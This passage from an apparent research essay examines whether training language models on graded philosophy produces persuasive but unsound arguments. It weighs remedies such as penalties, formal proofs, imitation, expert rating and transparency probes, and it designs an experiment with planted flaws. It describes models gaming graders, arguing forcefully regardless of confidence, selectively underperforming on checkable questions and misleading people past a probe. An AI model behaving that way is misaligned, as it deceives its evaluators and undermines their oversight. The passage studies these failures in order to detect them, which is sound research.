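The model then does best by being as persuasive as possible when p is above 0.5 and as unpersuasive as possible when p is below 0.5. It would argue as forcefully when it was 51% sure as when it was 99% sure. Making the penalty nine times as large would raise the threshold to 0.9.

Nobody appears to have tested this, and Dickens thinks it probably wouldn't work. He is unsure whether it would reduce or increase risk, and he wants a model that really is bad at arguing for falsehoods, not one that argues badly just to earn the reward. A model might learn to recognise questions with known answers and hold back only on those. The penalty would also miss tricks that work only in philosophy. It was easier for the penalties on dishonest prosecutors to work, because they applied to the same kind of speech that the researchers wanted to improve.

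Formal proofs would remove persuasion from part of the task, and Dickens cites several that have mattered in moral philosophy. In 2000, for example, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any theory of population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, implies at least one counterintuitive conclusion.

A proof can still mislead through its premises or the prose around it. Dickens summarised a theorem by John Harsanyi that derives a version of utilitarianism from assumptions about people's preferences, and a commenter pointed out that he had omitted an assumption about the social planner's preferences. One of the proofs Claude wrote for him contained an axiom that defined a small change partly through an example, introduced by "e.g.", which is too vague to check. A grader would have to make sure the formal premises match their descriptions in English.

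Carlsmith offers a broader list of research directions but no experiments testing them. One is to train on the work of the best human philosophers, especially examples that show someone extending a concept to an unfamiliar case. A model trained by imitation has no grader to fool, but the benefit may not last. After training on clean speeches, the Old Bailey prosecutors quickly returned to misconduct once persuasion was rewarded again.

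He also recommends expert evaluation, since people can sometimes recognise good reasoning that they couldn't have produced themselves. The expert ratings in LMCA and the grader trained on them are a start. Another suggestion is to study how philosophical habits generalise, for instance by letting a model search for reflective equilibrium and seeing what it concludes.

Transparency, the last item on the list that bears directly on sophistry, means examining how a model reaches a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. This would be valuable if it worked, because it wouldn't depend on how good an essay sounds. But the probe Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing on a model that had learned to mislead people.

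### An experiment on philosophy itself

A developer could measure the drift directly by training a model on graded philosophy and having experts assess the results. Short critiques of philosophical positions, like those in LMCA, would be a practical place to start. Three training runs would use an ordinary rubric reward, and three more would add one remedy, such as hiding criteria. Each setup needs several runs because chance alone can move a score by three points, as the repeated medical runs showed.

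The starting model and the six trained models would then each write a critique of the same 100 new positions, within the same word limit. Two groups would read the critiques in random order without knowing which model wrote them. To measure persuasiveness, ordinary educated readers would state their confidence in a position before and after reading a critique once. Philosophers with differing views would rate soundness after spending half an hour looking for flaws, with access to the literature and to a critic model's objections. If there were drift, the trained models' critiques would change readers' confidence more than the starting model's did, but the philosophers would not rate them as sounder.

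With two philosophers per critique, the soundness ratings would take

700 critiques × 2 philosophers × 0.5 hours = 700 hours

or about four months of full-time work for one person. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, the average difference between two models over 100 positions has a standard error of 0.3 × √2 ÷ √100, or about 0.04. One such comparison would usually detect a change of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would often miss a change of 0.05.

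The philosophers will miss some flaws too, so the experimenters should include critiques with planted flaws to measure how many they catch. Suppose the philosophers catch 80% of the planted flaws and find a serious flaw in 40% of a model's own critiques. If the model's own flaws are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, the true share is nearer 50% (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The experimenters should plant flaws in critiques from every model, trained and untrained. If the philosophers caught fewer of them in the trained models' critiques, training on one grader would have made the writing harder for experts to check as well.
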